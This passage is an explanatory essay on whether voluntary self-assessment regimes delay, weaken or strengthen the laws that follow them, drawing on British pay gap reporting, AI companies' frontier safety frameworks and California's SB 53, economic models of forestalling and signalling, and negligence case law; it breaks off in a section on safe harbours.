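# Do voluntary self-assessment regimes shape the mandatory rules that replace them?

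## What counts as a voluntary self-assessment regime, and what would it mean for one to shape a law?

In a voluntary self-assessment regime, organisations assess the risks of their own activities using a method that no law requires them to use. Such regimes have emerged in environmental planning, data protection, supply-chain management and, since 2023, the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have later turned parts of them into legal duties. There is little agreement on whether the voluntary phase delayed those duties, supplied their wording, weakened them or made them easier to introduce.

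British pay reporting is a small example. The Equality Act 2010 gave ministers a power to make employers publish the difference between men's and women's pay. The coalition government that took office that year left the power unused and instead set up a voluntary scheme called Think, Act, Report. It encouraged companies to identify gender equality problems in their workforce, act on them, and publish how they were doing. Nearly 300 employers signed up, but only seven published their pay gap. In *Government response Closing the Gender Pay Gap*, ministers gave that number as a reason for regulating. Since 2017 employers with 250 or more staff have had to publish set pay figures every year, although the regulations did not require them to analyse the figures or act on them.

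The scheme may have delayed pay reporting by some years. It may also have made reporting easier to introduce, because its poor results gave ministers an argument they had lacked in 2010. The resulting law adopted only the last of the scheme's three steps.

### The main terms

In a self-assessment, the organisation that runs an activity also examines it. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a study of impact assessment in several fields, uses the sociologist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability needs two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum, which can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On that view, a purely voluntary commitment falls short of accountability because the same organisation fills both roles. Data & Society grants that such commitments still have important effects. A self-assessment need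 not be voluntary, since many statutes require companies to assess themselves.

An impact assessment is a structured study of the harm a project or system may do and how to reduce it. An organisation makes the assessment before the project goes ahead, and it normally ends in a document. *What is IA*, by the field's professional association (IAIA), defines the "impact" as the difference between what would happen with the action and what would happen without it. Due diligence continues for as long as the business does. The organisation keeps looking for harm in its own operations and those of its suppliers, tries to prevent it, and accounts for what it has done.

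A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's written policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, over half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The companies have built more safety infrastructure than any law required, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) acknowledges, but they can revise their commitments unilaterally.

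Hard law consists of binding rules that a court or agency can enforce, while soft law consists of guidance, standards and official expectations without that force. A company's private promise is strictly neither, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves voluntary codes out of its classification unless following the code creates a formal presumption that the company meets a binding obligation already in force. Such a presumption is one way a voluntary text can gain legal weight before it becomes a statute. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works somewhat like this. Companies choose whether to sign, but signing is a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A safe harbour goes further and protects an organisation from liability if it follows a named standard.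 Codification goes furthest, with a legislature or regulator turning an existing practice into a legal duty.

Legal duties can be process duties, which oblige an organisation to carry out and document certain steps, or substantive duties, which oblige it to reach a set level of safety or refrain from an act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025, which makes the largest AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, mainly imposes process duties. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in 2025, also contained a substantive duty to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible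 Innovation, emphasises this contrast.

The distinction is less clear when a law compels a company to comply with its own document, as SB 53 does. A developer that has written "we will not release a model above this threshold" has made a substantive promise, which the state can now enforce. But the developer chose the threshold and may change it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

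### Three separate effects

A voluntary regime can affect whether a law passes, when it passes, and what it requires. Debates about self-regulation often treat these effects as one, but they can work against each other. A regime might delay a law for ten years and then give legislators a tested method that lets them require more than they would have dared to at the start. It might equally lead to an earlier law, because firms no longer mind a duty they already meet, but that duty would change little.

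Forestalling is voluntary action that prevents or delays a law by reducing the demand for it. Some authors call this "pre-emption", but lawyers also use that word for a national law or policy that displaces state laws. Forestalling bears on the first two effects. Entrenchment and strengthening are rival hypotheses mainly about the third.

Entrenchment occurs when a law requires no more than leading firms already did, and its requirements are then hard to raise. Legislators may copy leading practice into a first statute and build on it later, so the copying alone proves little. The evidence for entrenchment comes afterward, from amendments that fail, regulators who lack the power to update the standard, and firms that defend the statutory level as settled. A successful amendment that takes the duty well beyond the old leading practice is evidence against it.

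Strengthening occurs when a law demands more, or arrives sooner, because voluntary practice came first. Evidence of it would include legislators citing firms' own conduct as proof that a duty is workable, duties that go beyond anything the firms had done, or laws that arrive earlier in industries with a voluntary regime than in similar industries without one. It would count against strengthening if legislators dropped a duty that leading firms had already accepted and gave the voluntary regime as their reason.

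Testing for entrenchment means comparing the law with existing practice, while testing for strengthening means comparing it with the law that would have existed without the voluntary regime. Both hypotheses can therefore be true of one law at different times, for instance if it arrives early and then stays at the same level for decades. Both can also be false, because the voluntary regime may have made no difference. British pay reporting does not fit a simple account of entrenchment well. For about a decade, large employers only had to publish figures, but from spring 2027 they will also have to publish plans for closing the pay gap, under the timetable in the UK government's *Equality Action Plans and Outsourcing*.

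### Six points of comparison

Judging whether a law is stronger or weaker than the regime before it requires comparing them part by part. Six points are enough for most purposes: who assesses, what triggers the assessment, what it must cover, whether there is outside review (examination by a regulator, auditor or other party independent of the organisation), whether anyone publishes the result, and what happens after a bad result or a breach. These condense a list of ten components that Data & Society found across existing impact assessment practices. That list also includes the source of an assessment's legitimacy, which codification changes by definition, and public consultation, which fits under outside review if the organisation has to answer the comments it receives.

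Suppose the trade association for a country's drone delivery operators adopts a code under which members study each new route before they open it. Five years later, parliament passes a statute on the same subject.

| Comparison point | Voluntary code | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The operator | The operator |
| Trigger | Every new route | New routes with more than 50 flights a day |
| Coverage | Crash risk and noise | Crash risk and noise, in the code's own words |
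| Outside review | None | An inspector reads a sample of the studies |
| Publication | A summary, if the operator wishes | A summary, before the first flight |
| Consequence of a bad result | None | None |
| Consequence of a breach | The association may expel the member | A fine |

The statute is stricter than the code on review, publication and breach. It is looser on which routes need a study, since it exempts quiet ones, and is otherwise the same. Reporting that "the industry's code is now law" would be roughly right but would leave out most of what matters, in particular that under either regime an operator that finds a high risk of crashes may still open the route, so long as it has written the study. If parliament gave the inspector the power to refuse dangerous routes, this would add a substantive duty to a statute whose other duties are all procedural.

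The table does not show whether operators followed the code, and this affects the verdict. If half of them never wrote a study, the statute could produce far more assessments than the code did, despite the statute's narrower trigger.

### Three baselines for judging a law

The most obvious baseline is what firms said they would do, or what they were asked to do under a voluntary scheme. By this measure, the British pay regulations were less demanding than the voluntary scheme before them. Think, Act, Report encouraged employers to investigate the causes of inequality and to act, and it was aimed at organisations with 150 or more employees, whereas the legal duty begins at 250.

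The same regulations were a large step up from what employers had actually been doing. Only seven pay gaps had been published before the regulations required around 10,000 employers to publish theirs. The choice between these two baselines can reverse the conclusion, and advocates on either side will probably pick the one that suits them.

It is harder to establish whether companies follow their commitments than what those commitments say. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They used the commitments' wording to draw up 30 yes-or-no indicators, and gave a company a point for each one that its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. On the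 security of model weights (the trained parameters that someone could steal and run), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero in this method means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any, and companies have good reasons to keep their security practices private, so the figures probably understate those practices by an unknown amount. The differences between companies are still informative. A law set at the level of the best performers would require no change from those firms but a great deal from the others, so whether it counts as weak depends on which firms are considered. The definition of entrenchment therefore specifies leading firms and adds the condition that the requirements prove hard to raise.

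The remaining baseline is the stricter and looser rules that legislators proposed or other jurisdictions adopted. By the early 2020s, several European countries had set lower thresholds for pay reporting than Britain, including Spain at 50 employees and Sweden at ten. Earlier drafts of the same bill can also serve as a baseline. As SB 53 moved through the legislature, it lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded. Such comparisons show which alternatives were at least thinkable. They need some caution, because a sponsor may put demands into a first draft to trade them away, and foreign laws reflect the politics of the countries that passed them.

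Under IAIA's definition of impact, which applies to voluntary regimes as much as to dams or motorways, a regime's effect is the difference between the law that exists and the law that would exist if the regime had never begun. Nobody can observe that second law, so all three baselines are substitutes for it.

### Why causation is hard to show

Researchers who start from existing laws will miss the voluntary regimes that succeeded in preventing one. Suppose that ten industries adopt such regimes, and that demand for a law fades in six of them while the other four end up with statutes. The researchers would find only the four regimes that were followed by a law, and no sign of forestalling. Those four are also likely to be unrepresentative, since a scheme that visibly fails (seven employers out of nearly 300) gives legislators more reason to step in than one that works or appears to. Starting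 from the voluntary regimes is better, but the findings then depend on the date of the study. Think, Act, Report would have looked like a successful case of forestalling in 2014, when the legal power was unused, and like a stage on the way to regulation by 2017.

A scandal may also lead to both the voluntary scheme and the law. If a delivery drone in the invented country falls on a school, the trade association may write its code within a month, while parliament starts on a bill that takes three years. The statute may resemble the code, but it might have been identical if the code had never been written. The fact that the code came first is weak evidence that it shaped the statute, and so is similar wording if both sets of drafters consulted the same engineers.

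Firms may also adopt a voluntary regime because they expect a law, in which case the expected law shapes the regime. Wang and colleagues note that the companies that made the White House commitments said they intended to keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Fleckinger and Glachant's economic model, in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, starts from the assumption that firms want to get ahead of future policy. The new British pay plans are an extreme case, because the planned law produced the voluntary regime. Employers may publish the plans voluntarily now and must do so from spring 2027, subject to secondary legislation, according to the UK government's *Employer Action Plans*. A historian who looked only at those dates would miss the law's influence on the voluntary regime.

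Drafts, hearings and official explanations can partly address this problem by showing whether legislators had the voluntary regime in mind and how they used it. In SB 53, California's legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The voluntary regime thus served as both a model for the law and a reason to pass it. Such statements are better evidence than a sequence of dates, although legislators choose which reasons to give in public and may have had others.

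Experiments address the common-cause problem more directly, because the researcher decides who hears about a voluntary programme. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. These experiments measure how people respond to information about voluntary programmes, which is indirect evidence of how the programmes affect the text of a statute.

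## Why might early voluntary action delay, weaken or strengthen a law?

Most of the theory comes from the economics of pollution. Since the 1990s, economists have studied the question with game-theory models in which firms, citizens and a government act in a fixed order, each predicting what the next will do. The answer depends heavily on that order and on what the players can see. The models deal with cleaner factories and better products rather than risk assessments, so some of their assumptions may not hold for self-assessment regimes.

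### Doing just enough to stop a law

The basic model of forestalling comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000). In the model, firms move first and choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, possibly none. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the legal requirement depends on how much each spends. The firms then produce and sell their goods under whatever rules exist.

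Campaigning is expensive for citizens because they have to find out what the pollution does to them, work out which remedy would help, and agree on a strategy. Firms are few and know their own costs, so the model sets their cost of organising at zero.

Firms can prevent a law by acting voluntarily, and they need to do less when campaigning for the law would cost citizens more. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens, but organising and lobbying for it would cost them 30, leaving a net gain of 70. If the firms voluntarily do something worth 70 to citizens, citizens gain nothing by campaigning and no law follows. If the campaign would cost 60, voluntary action worth 40 is enough. If it would cost 100 or more, the firms need do nothing, because citizens would not have campaigned anyway.

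This arithmetic leaves out the model's assumption that voluntary action changes what a campaign would achieve. Citizens who already have some protection fight less hard for more, and firms that have already made the cheapest pollution cuts fight harder against further ones, which cost more. The law therefore adds smaller cuts than it would have without voluntary action, but the difference is less than what firms have already cut, so the total reduction in pollution is larger.

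Suppose every 10 of voluntary action raises the total after a campaign by 2. If firms have already done an amount V, citizens can stay at home and have V, or campaign and have 100 + 0.2V − 30. The two options are equal when V is 87.5. Citizens then have 87.5 without campaigning, compared with the 70 they would have had from campaigning against an industry that had done nothing. Maxwell and colleagues use similar reasoning to conclude that successful forestalling benefits both sides, because firms act only if they gain from it and citizens stay at home only if they are at least as well off as they would be after campaigning.

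That conclusion holds only if neither side's lobbying does much to change how well the other's works. It also compares forestalling a law with a costly political fight, and the same paper shows that such a fight tends to produce less pollution control than would be best for society. This is because citizens are numerous and each is tempted to leave the campaigning to others, so as a group they campaign less than their interests would justify. Voluntary action can leave pollution control even further from the best level.

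The model also implies that if firms try to forestall a law and fail, the law adds less to existing practice than it would have if they had done nothing, but the total that firms must achieve is higher. Someone who compared the law only with industry practice would therefore call it weak, even though it is stricter than the law that would otherwise have passed.

Firms do more voluntarily when citizens are better organised, but only up to a point. In the example, when a campaign costs citizens 10, firms would have to offer 112.5 to keep them from campaigning, which is more than the law itself would require. Unless lobbying would cost the firms a lot, they would rather lobby than make that offer, so voluntary action drops sharply. Maxwell and colleagues infer that a government which pays for citizens' groups to take part in regulation may destroy voluntary schemes that were serving those citizens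 fairly well.

Firms also face a free-rider problem. Each would like the others to hold off the law while it does nothing. Without coordination, they can forestall a law only when the required effort is small enough that each firm would rather match the others than see the attempt fail. Trade associations make larger efforts possible. The economist Thomas Lyon, a co-author of the model, gives the American chemical industry as an example in the policy magazine *Regulation* (2003). After the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's association found that Americans trusted chemical firms about as little as tobacco firms. It set up a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to comply, partly to prevent government intervention. According to a 1990 article that Maxwell and colleagues cite, Union Carbide later used the programme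 as a reason for refusing stricter environmental practices.

The model assumes that citizens can see how much the firms have done and that the firms cannot undo it. Maxwell and colleagues have in mind a cleaner technology built into a plant, or a legal agreement with a conservation group. They note that voluntary action would have no strategic effect if firms could undo it. Both assumptions matter for self-assessment, because a company's policy on how it assesses its own risks is usually easier to revise than a factory and harder for outsiders to check.

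### The evidence from toxic releases

From 1987, a federal law required American manufacturers to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals. Releases of 17 of these chemicals, which no regulation then limited, fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Maxwell and colleagues asked whether releases were lower in states where firms had more reason to fear a law. They measured that threat by the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents. Members of these groups care about pollution and already belong to an organisation that can campaign.

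Environmentalists may prefer to live in clean states, which would produce the same pattern without any threat. The researchers therefore predicted each state's membership from factors such as education and voting, then related the predicted figure to toxic releases per dollar of industrial output. One more member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate about 5% below the national average. The average state had 2.2 members per thousand, so the effect is moderate, and it is barely significant at the usual statistical threshold.

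In 1991 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked firms to cut the same 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for those that ignored the request. Over the next three years releases of these chemicals fell by 42%, while releases of the other chemicals that firms had to report fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that firms learned from the programme which chemicals the agency might regulate next. The EPA may also have picked chemicals that were easier to cut.

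These findings support the first half of the model, in which a greater threat leads to more voluntary action. They don't test the second half, in which voluntary action stops the law, because the data don't include which states later passed or dropped a bill. Investors' reactions may also explain some of the cuts. Maxwell and colleagues cite research in which the firms whose share prices fell most when the release figures first came out later reduced their emissions more than others in their industry.

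### When a leading firm commits before the rule is written

*Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) has a gloomier result. It models a market with two firms, one of which sells a better product, where "better" may mean less polluting. The regulator sets a minimum quality standard to maximise social welfare, and the firms do not lobby.

In the usual model, the regulator moves first, and its standard forces the low-quality firm to improve. The high-quality firm also improves, because its profits depend on being different, but the gap between them still narrows. Buyers can then switch more easily, so the firms compete harder on price. People buy more because products are better and prices are lower, and total welfare rises while the industry's profits fall. A leading firm has a reason to dislike a high minimum standard even if its own product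 would pass easily, because the standard brings its competitor closer in quality.

If the leading firm commits to a level of quality before the regulator writes the rule, the regulator has to take that level as given. In the model, it then sets a weaker standard than it would otherwise have chosen, partly because a tough standard can no longer raise the quality of both products, since the leader's is already fixed. Welfare falls because buyers lose some of the quality improvement and price competition that the stricter standard would have brought. The leader keeps more of its quality advantage over its rival, and probably gets some public praise for having gone beyond the law.

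*Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000), the published version of the model, warns that the longer a regulator takes to write a rule, the more opportunity a leading firm has to commit itself first. Regulators often take years to write a rule after a legislature orders one.

This result conflicts with the forestalling model, in which voluntary action before a law raises the total, but the two models start from different assumptions. Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms are identical and all want less regulation, and that a contest between lobbies determines the legal requirement. Lutz and colleagues assume that one firm is ahead and that the regulator adjusts to it. Their assumptions seem closer to an industry in which a few companies write detailed safety policies and the rest do little. However, their result is theoretical, involves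 only two firms, and concerns only the level of the first standard. Entrenchment also requires that the standard be hard to raise later, which the model doesn't address.

### Why a regulator might wait

In both of those models, the law comes at a fixed stage or not at all. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, also studied timing. They modeled public regulation, self-regulation and consumer boycotts together over time, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

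A voluntary scheme can delay a law before it has achieved anything, if it seems likely enough to succeed. Suppose that an industry causes harm of 10 a year and that writing and enforcing a law would cost the regulator 20. If firms will never act voluntarily, waiting a year only adds 10 of harm, so the regulator should legislate at once. But if there is a 60% chance that firms will solve the problem within the year, waiting saves an expected 12 and adds 10 of harm, so the regulator waits. If the chance were 40%, the expected saving would be only 8 and the regulator would act now. Firms that expect the regulator to wait have less reason to hurry, and the harm continues in the meantime.

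Egorov and Harstad also found that the effect of private pressure depends on whether a regulator is active. Without one, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts firms. When a regulator might step in, firms regulate themselves to keep it away, and they benefit at the activists' expense. The same voluntary code might therefore help campaigners in one country and hurt them in another. In an earlier version of the paper, Egorov and Harstad (2015) add that a boycott makes self-regulation more likely if there is no regulator and public regulation more likely if there is one. They point out that their model fits the greater use of self-regulation and activism in the United States and of public regulation in Europe, but many other explanations would also fit, and comparing two regions is not enough to tell which is right.

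Sometimes the failure of a proposed law produces the voluntary scheme. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed taxes on energy. It gave up by June after strong opposition, and later that year it announced a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon argues in *Regulation* that the American government's voluntary programmes tend to appear when there is little threat of a law, because agencies lack the power to do anything stronger. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) likewise observes that such agreements are fairly common without a strong threat, so the wish to forestall a law cannot explain all of them.

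In the Clinton case, the voluntary programme did not cause the absence of a law, at least at first, though it would be easy to assume so after finding a programme and no law. Lyon thinks such programmes can still do damage later. An industry that expects a friendly, subsidised scheme to follow a bill's defeat has more reason to spend money on defeating the bill and less reason to regulate itself beforehand.

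### Leaders that invite a stricter law

So far the firms have wanted less regulation. Some want more, usually because it would hurt their competitors.

In the 1930s DuPont developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. By the 1970s its patents had run out and CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits. Evidence was growing that they damaged the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, an international agreement, called for halving production by 1999. After new scientific findings in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999 and sped up its research on substitutes. In June 1990 governments amended the protocol to end production by 2000. DuPont was ahead of its rivals in substitutes and gained more than any other company from the change.

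Lyon, who tells this story in *Regulation*, explains it as a signal about costs. Governments often do not know how much a stricter rule would cost, and industries have an incentive to exaggerate. A firm that voluntarily does what the rule would require shows that the cost is bearable, which politicians may find more convincing than what lobbyists tell them.

Vincenzo Denicolò's *A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (2008) presents a formal model in which a firm that goes beyond the law can reveal that compliance costs are low, and so lead the government to adopt a stricter rule. Suppose, for example, a rule would bring benefits of 100 and the government thinks it equally likely to cost 50 or 170. The expected cost is 110, so the government does not regulate. Then one firm adopts the measure voluntarily. If only a firm facing the low cost would find this worthwhile, the government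 learns that the cost is 50 and makes the measure compulsory. The firm wanted that outcome because its rivals, which have not prepared, will pay more to comply than it does.

A firm's early action signals low compliance costs only if a firm with high costs would find it too expensive to do the same, so a promise that costs nothing to make gives the government no useful information. The government may also underestimate the rest of the industry's costs if the leader is unusually efficient. Lyon adds that a regulator who mainly wants to help a domestic firm could use the information to impose rules that reduce competition and do little for the environment. For CFCs, he thinks the environmental gains probably outweighed any such harm.

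The DuPont case is suggestive, but a common cause could explain both the company's announcement and the tighter protocol. The scientific findings of March 1988 came before both and gave governments a reason to act whether or not DuPont did. The company's offer could still have affected how far governments went, since a complete phase-out is easier to demand when the largest producer has said it can manage one.

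Voluntary action can also create supporters for a law by giving firms something to lose if it does not pass. By 2003, the aluminium company Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level. At a conference that year, one of its executives described its decision to testify for compulsory climate legislation and stressed that the law should count past reductions when allocating emission permits. The Bush administration was then promising credits to firms that cut emissions early, and these would have value only if compulsory limits followed. Lyon notes that the administration was asking industry for voluntary pledges that would reduce the demand for a law while giving a growing group of firms a financial interest in having one. Firms could also inflate their forecasts and claim credit for cuts they would have made anyway.

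According to Lyon, industries that act together are usually protecting themselves from regulation, while firms that act alone are more often looking for an advantage over competitors. If he is right, the number of firms that take part in a voluntary regime is a clue to its likely effect on the law. Experiments on public opinion also suggest that the number of participating firms matters.

### How people respond when firms act first

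*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, which the first section mentioned as indirect evidence, reports experiments on several groups of Americans. Its supplement (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018, *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*) describes two groups of activists: 2,374 people with links to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 who had signed an online petition on climate change. It also describes a group of 1,708 members of the general public and two samples of government officials and their staff, with 923 and 608 people.

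The questions covered six issues, including bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, insecticides and wind turbines. People first read the main arguments for and against a strict law and gave their opinion of it. They then imagined that companies had taken a voluntary step, and answered again. For plastic packaging, for example, the law would ban plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink. In the voluntary scenarios, either all or half of manufacturers used containers with at least 70% or at least 30% recycled content. The researchers then switched the share of companies, from all to half or the reverse, and asked a third time.

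The researchers converted the answers into a 0-to-100 scale of support for the law. The changes below are for the two groups of activists. Each activist answered on three issues, and the ranges show how the average varied between the first, second and third.

| Voluntary action | Audubon affiliates | Petition signatories |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, large step | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
| All companies, modest step | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
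| Half the companies, large step | −2 to −3 | −1 |
| Half the companies, modest step | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 |

Even among people who care enough about the environment to join a group or sign a petition, a modest voluntary step by a whole industry cut support for a strict law by more than ten points on most issues. A large step by half the industry hardly changed their support. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports that voters and officials also became less keen on strict laws when firms acted voluntarily. In a summary for general readers, Malhotra (2019) concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". In the simulations he reports, the side favouring regulation prevails in 68% of cases if companies do nothing, 16% if all companies take a modest step and 4% if all take a large one.

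*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reported in its 2017 working paper version that people responded "only when nearly all companies" in an industry joined. The published abstract instead reports that the effects were strongest when all companies did, and this softer wording seems right. Audubon affiliates who first heard about the whole industry acting did not change their support for regulation when they then heard about half of it acting, perhaps because half was now a disappointment. Those who heard about half first lowered their support by three to six points. In the first scenario on the first issue, before people had anything to compare it with, the drop was six to eight points. Action by half an industry can therefore win some goodwill, though much less than action by all of it. The scenarios offered only all or half, so they don't show what effect 80% or 90% would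 have.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the effects. People had to take it for granted that companies would do as they had agreed, which is the very thing that critics of a voluntary scheme tend to doubt. They gave their answers minutes apart. Of the officials whom the researchers emailed, fewer than one in ten completed the survey, and about three-quarters or more of those who did worked in local government, which would not normally decide on a national ban. (In the first of the two samples the effects were similar at local, state and federal level.)

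In the forestalling model's worked example, citizens stay at home because a campaign is no longer worth the expense. Answering a survey costs almost nothing, yet respondents' support fell in the experiments. That fits the part of the model in which people who already have some protection want additional protection less. It suggests that firms could forestall a law even if campaigning were cheap.

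### Why other experiments found the opposite

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (*Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2019) found that corporate action can raise people's support for a law. Both findings could be true, because "voluntary action" and "a law" can mean quite different things in different experiments.

One possible explanation is the strictness of the law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about measures that went far beyond what companies were offering, such as a ban on plastic containers when companies offered a minimum of recycled content, or a ban on genetically modified food when they offered labels. Someone who learns that all food companies will label such products may well decide that a ban is unnecessary and still want labelling to be compulsory, but the survey had no question that would record that view. In general, voluntary action might reduce support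 for laws that go far beyond it and increase support for laws that match it. If so, it would tend to move legislation towards existing practice, making a law more likely but a demanding law less likely.

The number of firms that have acted could also matter. A law seems to add little if the whole industry has acted, but if only one or two well-known companies have, people may conclude that the measure is affordable and that the others have no excuse. This is the signalling argument applied to the public instead of the regulator. The results for half an industry count somewhat against it, since support for a law stayed level or fell slightly. But those laws were much stricter than what the leading half had done, so the leaders' actions were poor evidence that the laws were affordable.

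The effect might also depend on what people already know. In the tuna question, respondents read that stocks were very low before they read about fishing companies, so they already knew there was a problem. When a risk is unfamiliar, a company that restricts its own product may give people their first reason to worry, and their support for a law could rise from a low base.

A single experiment could separate these explanations by varying the share of firms that act and the strictness of the proposed law, and by telling only some participants about the risk beforehand. If strictness is what matters, then as more firms act, support should rise for the law that copies current practice and fall for the ban, whether or not participants were told about the risk.

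### The signs each model predicts

Each model implies a different pattern in the drafts of a rule, the reasons officials gave for it and the positions individual firms took, so this evidence can help identify which model fits a real case.

| Model | What should be visible if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | Most of the industry acts together as the threat of a law grows; campaigns lose support and bills stall | Campaigns continue at the same strength after the industry has acted |
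| Weaker standard | One firm makes a costly commitment after lawmakers order a rule but before the regulator writes it; the final standard is below earlier drafts | The standard stays the same or rises after the commitment |
| Delay | Officials give the prospect of voluntary action as a reason to wait; the law comes once that prospect fades | The law takes just as long in similar industries where nobody expected voluntary action |
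| Signalling low costs | Officials cite a leading firm's experience as proof that a rule is affordable; the rule is stricter than earlier proposals | Officials had settled on the stricter rule before the firm acted |
| Raising rivals' costs | Firms that are ahead campaign for the law and those behind oppose it | The leading firms oppose the law, or it exempts their rivals |
| Change in public attitudes | Polls move after people hear of voluntary action: down for laws far beyond it, perhaps up for laws that match it | Support moves the same way for mild and strict laws |

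A leading firm that publicly supports regulation could fit more than one row, and how strict a standard it asks for helps to show which row applies. A firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs should ask for a standard that it can meet and they cannot. A firm that wants to preserve the gap between itself and its rivals, as in the model by Lutz and colleagues, should prefer a minimum standard that the rivals can meet without improving much.

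## How does industry practice get into statutes and court rulings?

Industry practice can enter a law when legislators write it or when courts interpret it. The economic models mostly omit these stages and treat a law as a single level that a government sets higher or lower. Legislators can copy a voluntary text into a statute, refer to it, or protect firms that follow it. Courts can look to common practice when they decide what counts as reasonable care, or accept a firm's own procedures as proof that it has obeyed a law. These routes differ in who can raise the standard afterwards.

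### Copying a text and referring to one

When a legislature copies a voluntary code into a statute, only the legislature can change the statute, so it stays the same even if the industry improves its own code the following year.

A statute can instead refer to a standard that another body maintains. If it names a particular edition, the effect is much the same as copying. If it refers to the latest edition, or to "best practices" in general, the legal duty changes whenever the standard or the practice does, without a vote. This keeps the law up to date, but firms often help write such standards and so keep some control over their legal duties.

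California's SB 53, which turned AI companies' safety frameworks into a legal duty, refers only loosely to outside standards. Developers must disclose whether and how far they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but they need not adopt any. Bills in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska then copied or extended California's approach, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey of state legislation for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Some of these bills would require developers to build outside standards into their frameworks.

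Two of the Illinois bills, SB 3312 and HB 4799, would also require that the same outside standards be considered in any later amendments or regulations under the statute. That could help entrench industry practice, because officials would have to start from it, although they could still go beyond it.

### Custom as evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the practice of other firms in the same business is obvious evidence. The best-known American ruling on how much weight this evidence deserves is Judge Learned Hand's in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale rose off New Jersey, and one barge from each tow sank. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, with which it could have heard weather warnings in time to shelter.

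Most tugs on that coast had no radio supplied by their owners either. Hand wrote that only one line equipped its tugs with radios, although adequate sets were cheap and fairly reliable, in a passage that Whitney, an economist at Occidental College, gives to students. Hand still held that the tugs in the case should have carried radios. He reasoned that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and "courts must in the end say what is required". Judges were still quoting those lines around 2000, according to Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of later citations.

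Under this rule, a voluntary regime can raise the legal demands on firms that ignore it before any legislature acts. A company that skips a risk assessment its competitors all carry out will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Following industry practice is a good defence, but a court may still find the whole industry careless. In theory, this makes custom the route least likely to lead to entrenchment, though a court can act only after someone has suffered harm and sued, and it needs grounds for thinking that a better precaution was available. That is easier to show for a cheap radio than for a new method of assessing risk.

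Two voluntary documents are likely to come up in American court cases about AI. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Both mostly describe processes, and neither sets a level of safety that a system must reach.

Rulings involving a school district and a cruise line show that courts accept voluntary guidelines as evidence in general, and it is reasonable to expect the same for AI. Fryc cites these rulings to argue that courts are already using frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care, but they do not establish that. Fryc also lists cases in which following industry standards did not protect manufacturers from punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish. One manufacturer had resisted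 safer designs to save money, and another knew of a remaining risk and did not warn anyone.

### Safe harbours and the state AI laws

Under a full safe harbour, a court cannot do as Hand did and hold a firm that followed the named standard liable because that standard was too low. The standard is the most the law can require of that firm until legislators change it.

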